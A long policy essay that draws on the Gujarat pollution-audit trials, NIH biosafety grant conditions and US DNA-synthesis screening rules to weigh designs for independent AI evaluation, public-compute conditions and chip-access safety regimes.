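In Illinois, AI developers will choose their own auditors and may pay them. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar arrangement from 1996. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran two randomised trials there with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), starting in 2009. One trial changed who chose and paid the auditors, and the other doubled how often officials inspected plants. GPCB was responsible for about 20,000 plants and, like a small AI regulator, had to decide how far to trust private auditors and where to send its own staff.

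### How plants bought good audits

Gujarat's High Court introduced a scheme that required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB). The scheme looked strict because GPCB recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

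But the plant hired and paid the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. GPCB considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

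Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for soot and dust in boiler smoke, and they put 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. When independent engineers measured the same pollutant at these plants, 59 per cent of their readings were over the limit.

### The audit experiment

The trial covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a reformed system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

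- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more.

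To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

**score = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-check readings**

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. The standard deviation for sulphur dioxide was 108 parts per million. If an auditor reported 35, just under the limit of 40, and the re-check found 89, the score would be −0.5. The researchers combined the scores for water and air pollutants and ranked the auditors. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

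### Fewer false passes, and somewhat less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the engineers re-checked plants in both groups. The table combines the study's estimates for all pollutants.

| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Re-check readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

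The reform therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. It did so by changing how audit firms behaved, not by attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, so the study could compare each firm with itself. When working under the reformed system, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit.

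About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and air pollution showed no clear change. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the size of the estimate depends on a few of them. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimate. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the plants that produced them had long records of violations.

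GPCB's penalties explain why only these plants responded. The board could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off, which is a simple form of resource-based leverage. It took or threatened these steps in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70 per cent when pollution was over ten times the limit. An accurate report could therefore be disastrous for an extreme polluter but made little difference to a plant closer to the limit. An AI regulator that pays for honest evaluations but rarely acts on them should expect a similarly limited response.

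### What the bundle leaves open

The researchers introduced all parts of the reform together, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. A regulator that adopted only central payment could not count on an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more but not re-checked can take the money and keep inventing readings. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone re-checks the work. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

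Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. At that point, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise the timing, and something else may have changed that January.

The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who did the re-checks might have started to collude with auditors. GPCB still found the results convincing enough to change its rules in January 2015. *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a page from IGC, a research centre that helped fund the study, lists random assignment, central payment or fixed fees, and random re-checks among the new guidelines, but not pay for accuracy.

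### Why more inspections did little

The second trial was about GPCB's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how GPCB doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, with the extra visits also assigned at random. The trial had 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit trial, and half were assigned to the higher inspection rate. The researchers balanced the two treatments so they could study each separately. GPCB had inspected the average plant only about 1.2 times in the year before the trial.

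Compliance rose only slightly, mainly because some plants just above the limit moved just below it. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) estimates that average pollution fell by 0.016 standard deviations among plants that had not also received a reminder letter, a change indistinguishable from zero. The letters had no significant effect either.

On the extra visits, inspectors found many more plants above the limit, but no more of the extreme polluters that GPCB punished severely. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspection reports came from plants with extra visits, and they treated similar findings much the same way in both groups. At each stage of a case, the officials took no further action about 83 per cent of the time.

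GPCB already had a good idea of where the worst polluters were. It visited half of all plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Extra random visits then add little. If a regulator will punish only the worst five of 100 plants and adds 100 visits at random, about 95 go to plants that have no penalty to fear, and the other five go to plants it already visits often. In the earlier condition for deterrence, the extra visits raised q, the chance of detection, but left w, the chance of a serious sanction, close to zero for an ordinary violation.

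Most plants had installed the equipment the law required, and it worked well when they ran it. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the economists' own summary of their research, compares GPCB's approach with impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred. The economists would prefer milder penalties that violators are more likely to face. That agrees with the earlier argument for sanctions that start low, but neither trial tested this approach.

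Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the trial's data and estimate that inspections chosen by GPCB reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate is less certain than the finding that random visits did little, because no group of plants in the trial received extra visits chosen by GPCB. The model also assumes that the regulator uses its discretion to reduce pollution as much as it can, which would be wrong if officials used it to protect friends or punish critics.

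Random re-checks were part of a successful reform, while random inspections achieved little, because the penalties for a bad result differed. In the second year of the audit trial, an auditor could lose money for ordinary misreporting at any plant, whereas a plant that an inspector found slightly over the limit usually lost nothing.

### A version for AI evaluations

Proposals to separate AI auditors from the companies they audit predate the current state laws. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) suggests giving early access to a group of auditors the developer did not select, since developers may otherwise pick sympathetic ones. The Gujarat reform indicates how these proposals could work in practice.

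A law would require each large developer to pay a levy into a fund held by the regulator. Suppose, hypothetically, that six developers each release three major models a year and a thorough evaluation costs $2 million. The 18 evaluations would cost $36 million, and repeating a fifth of the tests would add $7.2 million. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion, the levy would be about 4 cents for every $100 they earn. That is too small to be a serious objection, although developers might lobby to shrink the fund. The Gujarat trial provides no evidence about such lobbying, because the researchers raised the money for it themselves.

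The regulator would keep a list of qualified evaluators and, for each developer, randomly pick one without a conflict of interest. Picking a new evaluator every year would waste effort, because each one needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing, and two or three years might suit AI.

A second evaluator would then repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. The regulator should have a copy of that version secured before testing starts. Otherwise, the developer could fix a fault between the two tests and make the first evaluator look careless. Neither the developer nor the first evaluator should know in advance which tests the second evaluator will repeat.

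Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should not depend on the result of the audit. Gujarat's bonus met that condition, because auditors earned it when their findings matched the re-check, whether the plant passed or failed.

The regulator's few inspectors, by contrast, would mostly go where there was already some sign of trouble, such as a whistleblower's report, a recent accident or a disagreement between two evaluators. A few of their visits should still be random, because GPCB had poor information about pollution even though its targeting was useful, and an AI regulator will sometimes look in the wrong place. Random visits would also make it harder to use inspections against a company that ministers dislike, a motive some people suspected behind the June export order against Anthropic.

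### Where the comparison weakens

Gujarat's auditors measured a known quantity against a legal limit, and the engineers who re-checked their readings used the same methods. AI safety has no such measure, so if one evaluator finds a jailbreak in three days and a second finds nothing, the first may be better at the job. A bonus for agreement would punish the evaluator who found the flaw. Pay for accuracy should therefore apply only to tests that a competent team can reproduce, such as a fixed set of hacking tasks. For open-ended attacks, the second team could check whether a reported jailbreak works, and the regulator could pay extra if it does.

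The shortage of evaluators makes random assignment harder. As with the EU's outside evaluators, barring everyone with ties to the industry could leave too few candidates. If there are eight qualified groups and five have recently worked for a developer, only three can go into the draw, and one or two of those may be busy. The developer can guess which group will be assigned and has a reason to stay on good terms with all three. The regulator could use some of the levy to train new groups, although that would take years.

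Developers also have much more to offer an evaluator than a small textile plant did. Suppose an evaluation firm makes a profit of $300,000 on each assignment and expects ten more, so that losing its place on the list would cost it $3 million. If it hides one bad result, and a repeat test has a one in five chance of exposing this, its expected loss is $600,000. A developer that stands to gain $100 million from an earlier release could easily offer more, perhaps as a consulting contract the following year. *Outsider Oversight* proposes a board that could discipline auditors and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. An AI scheme would need such rules much more than Gujarat did.

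There are too few developers to repeat the Gujarat trial on them. Comparing three companies under one system with three under another would reveal only a very large effect. The regulator could instead compare individual tests. For a year, it could have two sets of evaluators, one chosen by the developers and one assigned by the regulator, separately test the same 18 models. If both sets ran the same ten tests on each model, that would give 180 pairs of results. The pairs would not be fully independent, because the same few companies and evaluators would recur, but they would show whether the developers' chosen evaluators tended to rate models as safer.

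Secrecy also makes re-checks harder, because the second team needs the same access as the first. An engineer in Gujarat needed only to reach the chimney or the waste pipe. A second AI evaluator might need an unreleased model and details of its safeguards, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. That risk would give developers a fair reason to resist re-checks, but they could also use it as an excuse. The regulator could have both teams work in the same secure facility, but it would have to write their confidentiality terms itself. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* warns that auditors may have to keep shortcomings from the public, and repeat tests would be pointless if an evaluator could not report a disagreement even to the regulator.

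## Conditions on public research grants and computing time

A government that funds research can stop a laboratory's grant, much as Gujarat's pollution board could have a plant's electricity cut off. It can often attach safety rules to the money without a new law, and the United States has governed much of its genetic research this way for nearly 50 years. Public programmes that give researchers computing time could attach safety rules to AI research in the same way, although frontier developers barely need these programmes.

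### How the NIH Guidelines bind a university

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, publishes safety rules for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. Recombinant DNA consists of joined pieces of genetic material that can replicate in a living cell. NIH calls its rules guidelines, but an institution that takes NIH money for such work must follow them as a condition of the grant.

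In the current edition, from NIH (2024), the condition applies to all such research at the institution, whoever funds it. Suppose a university receives $40 million a year from NIH for genetic research, and a private foundation funds another genetic research project there for $1 million. If the team on that project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend the $40 million. The university therefore has a strong reason to supervise a project that NIH doesn't fund.

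Each institution must set up an Institutional Biosafety Committee with at least five members. Two of them must represent the surrounding community and have no tie to the institution beyond the committee. Members may not review projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in.

The approval a researcher needs depends on how dangerous the experiment is. Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin requires approval from both NIH and the committee. Many experiments with disease-causing organisms need only the committee's approval. For some low-risk work, researchers only have to notify the committee when they start. NIH exempts the safest experiments.

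NIH leaves most of the checking to the institutions, which must report significant violations, accidents and illnesses within 30 days. Anyone else can report a breach. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of its grant terms, also requires committees to publish the minutes of meetings held since June 2025.

After a breach, NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for the project and for other recombinant research at the institution. It can instead require the institution to get its approval before starting any recombinant project. This would slow recombinant research across the campus without closing any laboratory, so it is a more credible threat than cutting off all funds.

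The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, as when a company pays for its own audit. Most committee members may work for the institution, which risks losing its grants when it reports a violation. The outside members and public minutes reduce this conflict but don't remove it.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a broader policy to replace the guidelines. It would cover biomedical laboratory research with any biohazard, including unmodified pathogens, at every institution that receives NIH money. Institutions would need a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for up to four years, and would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they learned of them.

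NIH's draft policy would also let institutions send confidential reports of near misses to a separate research centre. NIH promises not to use these reports in funding decisions unless the incident infected someone or released something into the environment. The consultation on the draft closed on 19 October 2026. An AI regulator could borrow this idea to keep developers candid with testers such as CAISI.

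### Laboratories that take no public money

A biotechnology company that receives no NIH support doesn't have to follow the NIH guidelines, though NIH encourages it to. A university researcher can't avoid them by finding a private sponsor for one project, but could by moving to such a company.

Anyone who works with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins the federal government lists as especially dangerous, must follow federal regulations regardless of funding. But a July 2026 Congressional Research Service report, as summarised by Legis1, found no single federal law enforcing biosafety beyond the Select Agent Program. A private laboratory working with an unlisted organism can therefore face much less federal oversight than a university doing the same experiment.

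The government's latest policy on high-risk biology has the same gap. It prohibits federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful, but a ban on federal funding does not stop private sponsors from funding it. The government issued the policy on 20 July 2026 to replace one from 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *IBC Policies & Guidelines*.

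The policy also shows how much a policy office depends on the agencies that fund research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives federal agencies 120 days to write instructions for implementing it. Until its own instructions are ready, NIH is pausing research it has flagged as potentially dangerous. A delay therefore won't let that research restart, but it could hold up safe projects that NIH flagged by mistake.

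### A duty on buyers meant to change suppliers

Laboratories order custom synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A careful supplier checks each order for sequences associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds any, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

Screening nucleic acid orders costs money and delays them. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip screening may win business from those who do it. US screening guidance was voluntary from 2010 until Executive Order 14110 of 2023 led to a funding condition, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

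The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and has no inspectors to send to DNA companies, but other federal agencies fund many of those companies' customers. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) gave the agencies 180 days to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed its screening practices. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024) gives the starting date as 26 October 2024 and lists the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy among the agencies involved.

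The framework was supposed to work through the market. Suppose a DNA company makes $3 million a year in profit from federally funded laboratories, and screening costs it $2 million. It should screen to keep those customers, and once it has paid for the system, it may as well screen everyone's orders. A competitor with the same screening costs that makes only $1 million from such laboratories would do better to stop selling to them. It could then undercut the first company's prices for private customers, including those who don't want to answer questions about their orders.

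At least two suppliers published statements about the framework. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening* attests that the company complies with it. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* explicitly mentions the rule on federally funded buyers. Both statements suggest that suppliers responded to the duty on buyers, but not that they changed how they screened. Blue Heron belonged to an industry group with its own screening protocol, and suppliers vouched for their own compliance under the framework.

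### Eighteen months of uncertainty

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) sent a letter asking whether a new framework existed, and in July the Congressional Research Service still could not tell whether one did.

It was also unclear whether the old framework still applied. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the May 2025 order as cancelling the funding requirement, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, treated the screening standard as in force in October 2026. Ram expected it to tighten on 13 October, when suppliers would have to detect sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences resembled nothing on a government list. The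 guidance suppliers needed for this had not appeared.

*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from the federal preparedness agency ASPR, stated that agencies would revise or replace the framework but gave no date. A supplier deciding whether to buy a better screening system therefore had good reason to wait. OSTP relied on the agencies' power over grants to enforce its policy, but the agencies could not do so consistently while nobody was sure what the policy was.

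### The replacement of November 2026

The White House published NSTM-6, its new DNA screening policy for federal grantees, on 5 November 2026. The government will phase the policy in and enforce it fully from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it differs from the old policy.

| Question | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
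|---|---|---|
| Who must use approved suppliers? | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same recipients, including those funded through another grantee |
| How does a supplier qualify? | It attests to its own compliance | It is certified and uses a screener that NIST has verified |
| What about machines that make DNA inside a laboratory? | Covers their sale | Also requires new machines to refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
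| Are privately funded buyers covered? | No | No |

Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will run mock attacks on screeners and suppliers to see whether they catch dangerous orders. These tests are much better than trusting suppliers' own statements, and they resemble the surprise re-checks in Gujarat.

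A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a reason to control purchases centrally.

The policy does not provide the staff and money it depends on. NIST has to write the standards, verify screeners and run the tests, but only "subject to the availability of funding". 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but isn't sure NIST will get enough money to do so much so quickly.

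Other experts quoted there point to ways around the rules. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could split an order into short pieces and use several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to replace DNA machines already in use. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio shares some of these concerns. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) report that because of new assembly techniques, screening gene-length orders is not enough on its own.

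The policy's largest gap is still that it doesn't cover privately funded purchases. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant, so the policy would stop them only if suppliers screened all their customers. The government says it wants to encourage this, but NTI points out that it provides no way to make suppliers do so.

Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about the market and suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to American customers could lead foreign suppliers to screen too. That seems plausible for large companies that sell to universities in many countries. A small company with only private customers would still gain nothing from paying for certification.

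Extending gene synthesis screening beyond federally funded research requires legislation. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged OSTP to approach Congress about this early. A Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting a legal requirement. AI companies have reason to want safeguards at the point where someone tries to obtain DNA because, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports, AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures.

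### What public AI computers ask of their users

The United States, Britain, the European Union and California have each set up a programme to provide computing power for AI research, but none of these programmes is mainly a tool for AI safety.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation uses it to give American researchers and teachers time on government computers and on capacity that companies donate. The task force that planned it recommended in 2023 that the operator review proposed research for its effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Such a review might screen out an abusive face-recognition project, but it wouldn't test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

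Britain's AI Research Resource includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government allocates much of their computing time through research competitions, so it could attach a safety condition to one competition without changing the terms for other users. The AI Security Institute's grants work differently, by influencing what researchers study.

EuroHPC, which the EU runs with European countries and private partners, provides supercomputers for universities, public bodies and companies. A 2024 regulation extended its work to AI start-ups, with the stated aim of boosting European leadership in "trustworthy" AI. Start-ups that place a general-purpose model on the EU market have to follow the AI Act whether or not they trained the model on EuroHPC's supercomputers.

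CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California, is still mostly a plan. The state's SB 53 of 2025 created a consortium to design the cluster and report to legislators by 1 January 2027, provided the legislature funded the work. The cluster is meant to advance AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable, but the law leaves the consortium to recommend who could use it and on what terms.

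The NAIRR report, the EuroHPC regulation and SB 53 all mention values that a safety condition could serve, but none makes computing time depend on testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. That is understandable, because many users train small models or apply AI to subjects such as weather and medicine. A full safety evaluation would cost some of them more than their experiments do.

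The NIH Guidelines suggest a less burdensome approach, in which the required approval depends on the risk. A computing centre could exempt small projects, ask a university committee to review larger ones, and send the few that might produce models with dangerous abilities to a government evaluator. The centre could first sort projects by the number of chips it has allotted to each, which it already knows. But it should also ask what each project is for, because a small model trained on pathogen data may be riskier than a large one that translates novels.

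A public centre could also copy NIH's institution-wide condition. A university that accepted computing time would then have to follow the same safety rules when its researchers rented chips from Amazon. A small allocation would bring much more research under the rules, although a university that needed little public computing time might refuse it.

### Which developers public computing can influence

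EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. It drew about 16 megawatts when it ran the standard test for ranking supercomputers in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, first among operational AI data centres at about 946 megawatts:

**946 ÷ 16 ≈ 59**

This ratio is rough because the capacity of a whole data centre includes cooling and other equipment. The gap is still large for a larger public machine. Aurora, a US government supercomputer in Illinois, drew about 39 megawatts in the same ranking, and Colossus 2's capacity is about 24 times that.

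A single user with all of JUPITER could still train a large model, reaching 10^26 FLOP in about four months at 40 per cent utilisation. But a public machine has many users, and a team with 5 per cent of the chips would need about eight months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Safety rules that applied only above the thresholds written for frontier developers would therefore miss most users of public machines.

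Frontier developers can do without JUPITER, but a university team might have no affordable substitute, so it would accept almost any reasonable condition. Young companies fall between the two. They may agree to testing while they depend on free computing time, then raise money and move to a commercial cloud. If the testing condition ended with the allocation, a company would no longer have to comply just as it became able to train more powerful models. The centre could require continued testing of any model trained on its machines, but it would need a contract it could enforce after the user had left.

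### A funding condition aimed at state regulators

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which uses federal money to discourage states from regulating AI. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify state AI laws it considered "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* reports that states with such laws would become ineligible for part of the federal broadband programme "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

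The money at risk is what remains for purposes other than building broadband networks, about $21 billion by an estimate Lawfare cites. That averages $420 million for each of the 50 states, although the actual amounts differ. Agencies also had to consider attaching conditions to other grants. According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, a state could have to refrain from passing such a law or, if it already had one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant.

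Here, control over resources is used as leverage over regulators. The Commerce Department was told to look for state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. A state that required safety reports or published audit summaries could therefore be listed, and would then have to choose between supervising a few AI companies and paying for its residents' internet access.

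The legal basis for making broadband funding depend on states' AI policy is doubtful. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* explains that the constitutional tests for federal grants to states include whether a condition is unambiguous, whether it relates to the federal interest in the programme, and whether it is so coercive that it compels a state's policy choice. Lawfare argues that the broadband statute does not clearly allow a condition on AI policy. A critic quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* adds that the statute never mentions AI.

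The administration's best answer is that conflicting state laws could hold back AI services that rely on fast networks, which would reduce the value of the broadband investment. This connection is less direct than the one behind the NIH Guidelines, where the funding and the safety rules concern the same kind of research. Universities also know the rules before they accept an NIH grant, whereas states joined the broadband programme years before this condition existed.

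An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to withhold money or win in court. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to challenge state AI laws. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* still described lawsuits by the states as something to expect in March, so the broadband condition was untested at that point.

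The threat did not deter the states that matter most to AI developers. California's law on frontier AI took effect three weeks after the order. Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following summer, and California added rules for auditors in September. Other states may have dropped or weakened bills to protect their funding, but that would be much harder to observe.

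## Proposals to make chips conditional on safety oversight

Public supercomputers are too small to give a government much influence over frontier developers, and American chip licences impose security conditions but don't require tests of models. Some researchers propose going further and allowing a developer to buy large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts safety oversight. No government has adopted such a rule.

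In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explains how access to chips could be made conditional on safety oversight. He dated the paper September 2024 but posted it in July 2025, and it builds on American reporting duties that President Trump had revoked before it was posted.

### What a developer would have to accept

At first, a developer would have to notify the government of any planned training run above a compute threshold, for which Belfield uses 10^26 FLOP. As models became more capable, the developer would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, covering the model's expected abilities, the developer's security and its testing plans. Eventually, the developer might need a regulator's approval before starting the run, as companies already do for rocket launches.

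It would also have to protect the model from theft. Belfield refers to a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 no company had reached level 3, the level at which a company could probably stop theft by criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

To catch undeclared runs, auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. One proposed method sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, though the challenge doesn't show the auditor what the chip is computing. The government would halt runs that broke the rules and could punish both the developer and the data centre.

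Independent evaluators, such as government safety institutes, would test the model during and after training. The regulator would then decide whether the developer could release it, and could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training first.

A company that refused this oversight could not accumulate the chips it needs for a frontier training run. Belfield leaves open how the regulator should treat a member that commits a small breach, such as a late notification. Delaying the next delivery by a few weeks would be a more credible penalty than cutting off the member's supply entirely.

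### Three international versions

Domestic rules would not bind a rival abroad, so Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would set common standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. He expects it to develop slowly. Members of the nuclear agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model for inspections.

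Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A country that failed could reform and start buying again. Belfield thinks the agreement could begin with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because they control the main steps in chip production. Because the penalty would apply to the whole country, a careful company could lose its supply of chips if its government failed to supervise a careless one. That is unfair to the careful company, but it gives it a reason to lobby for proper supervision.

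In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping frontier training, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that sees AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would not need permission.

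The draft would also require countries to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for this today and propose building up to it in stages.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would put part of the control inside the chip. Under offline licensing, which works without an internet connection, a chip is licensed to perform a fixed number of operations and then slows down or stops until an authority renews its licence. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to switch on later, so remote control over a chip's functions has a commercial precedent.

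| | Belfield's regime | Draft US–China agreement | Compute Pause Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Supervise frontier training | Stop it | Be able to stop it |
| Who decides | National regulators, later with an international agency | The United States and China, each with a veto | A national regulator or treaty body |
| What a developer loses | New chips | Permission to train, and unmonitored use of its chips | Use of chips it already has |
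| What is missing | Agreement among allies | Agreement between rivals | Chips that resist tampering |

Of these proposals, Belfield's would require the least change because it extends existing controls. But even the Diffusion Rule, which required no safety tests, lasted only months.

### How a shared condition changes a race

An invented example with two developers, A and B, shows what a rule on chips could achieve. Each chooses whether to develop its next model safely or unsafely. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

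| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A is unsafe** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B is safe, A gets 10 by being unsafe and 8 by being safe. If B is unsafe, A gets 4 by being unsafe and 2 by being safe. A therefore does better by being unsafe whatever B does, and B is in the same position. They end up with 4 each, although both would prefer 8.

Now a regulator controls the chips that both developers need, and unsafe conduct carries an expected loss of 3. For example, there could be a 50 per cent chance of detection, a 60 per cent chance that the regulator then follows through, and a loss of 10 if it does. Unsafe conduct is now worth 7 against a safe rival and 1 against an unsafe one. Safe conduct is still worth 8 and 2, so each developer chooses it without having to trust the other. Any expected loss above 2 has this effect, because without it a developer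 gains 2 by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe or not.

With a loss of 1, both developers would still choose unsafe development, and each would get 3 instead of 4. They would be worse off than with no rule, and nobody would be safer. If faulty tests give even a safe developer an expected loss of 1, the loss for unsafe development has to exceed 3.

Suppose the rule covers A, but B buys its chips elsewhere. A still behaves safely, since it would get only 1 by being unsafe. B remains unsafe and gets 10, while A gets 2. The rule has made A safe, as intended, but has also put the less careful company ahead. A got 4 without the rule, so it has good reason to lobby against it or move abroad. A condition on Nvidia's sales alone could produce this result within one country, because Google designs its own AI chips.

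The example assumes that the regulator can tell safe from unsafe development. It also counts only the payoffs to the two companies. Their combined payoff rises from 8 to 12 when only A is covered, but this total excludes any harm B's model does to other people.

### How a low safety standard can backfire

A weak rule can also reduce safety when the companies are partners. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The regulator announces minimum safety levels for one or both of them. The two companies agree how to share the revenue, the developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can then make it safer. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

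In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. If s is the safety level the developer hands over, t is the final level and they share revenue equally, their profits are:

**developer: t/2 − s²**

**specialist: t/2 − (t − s)²**

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875, or 3/16.

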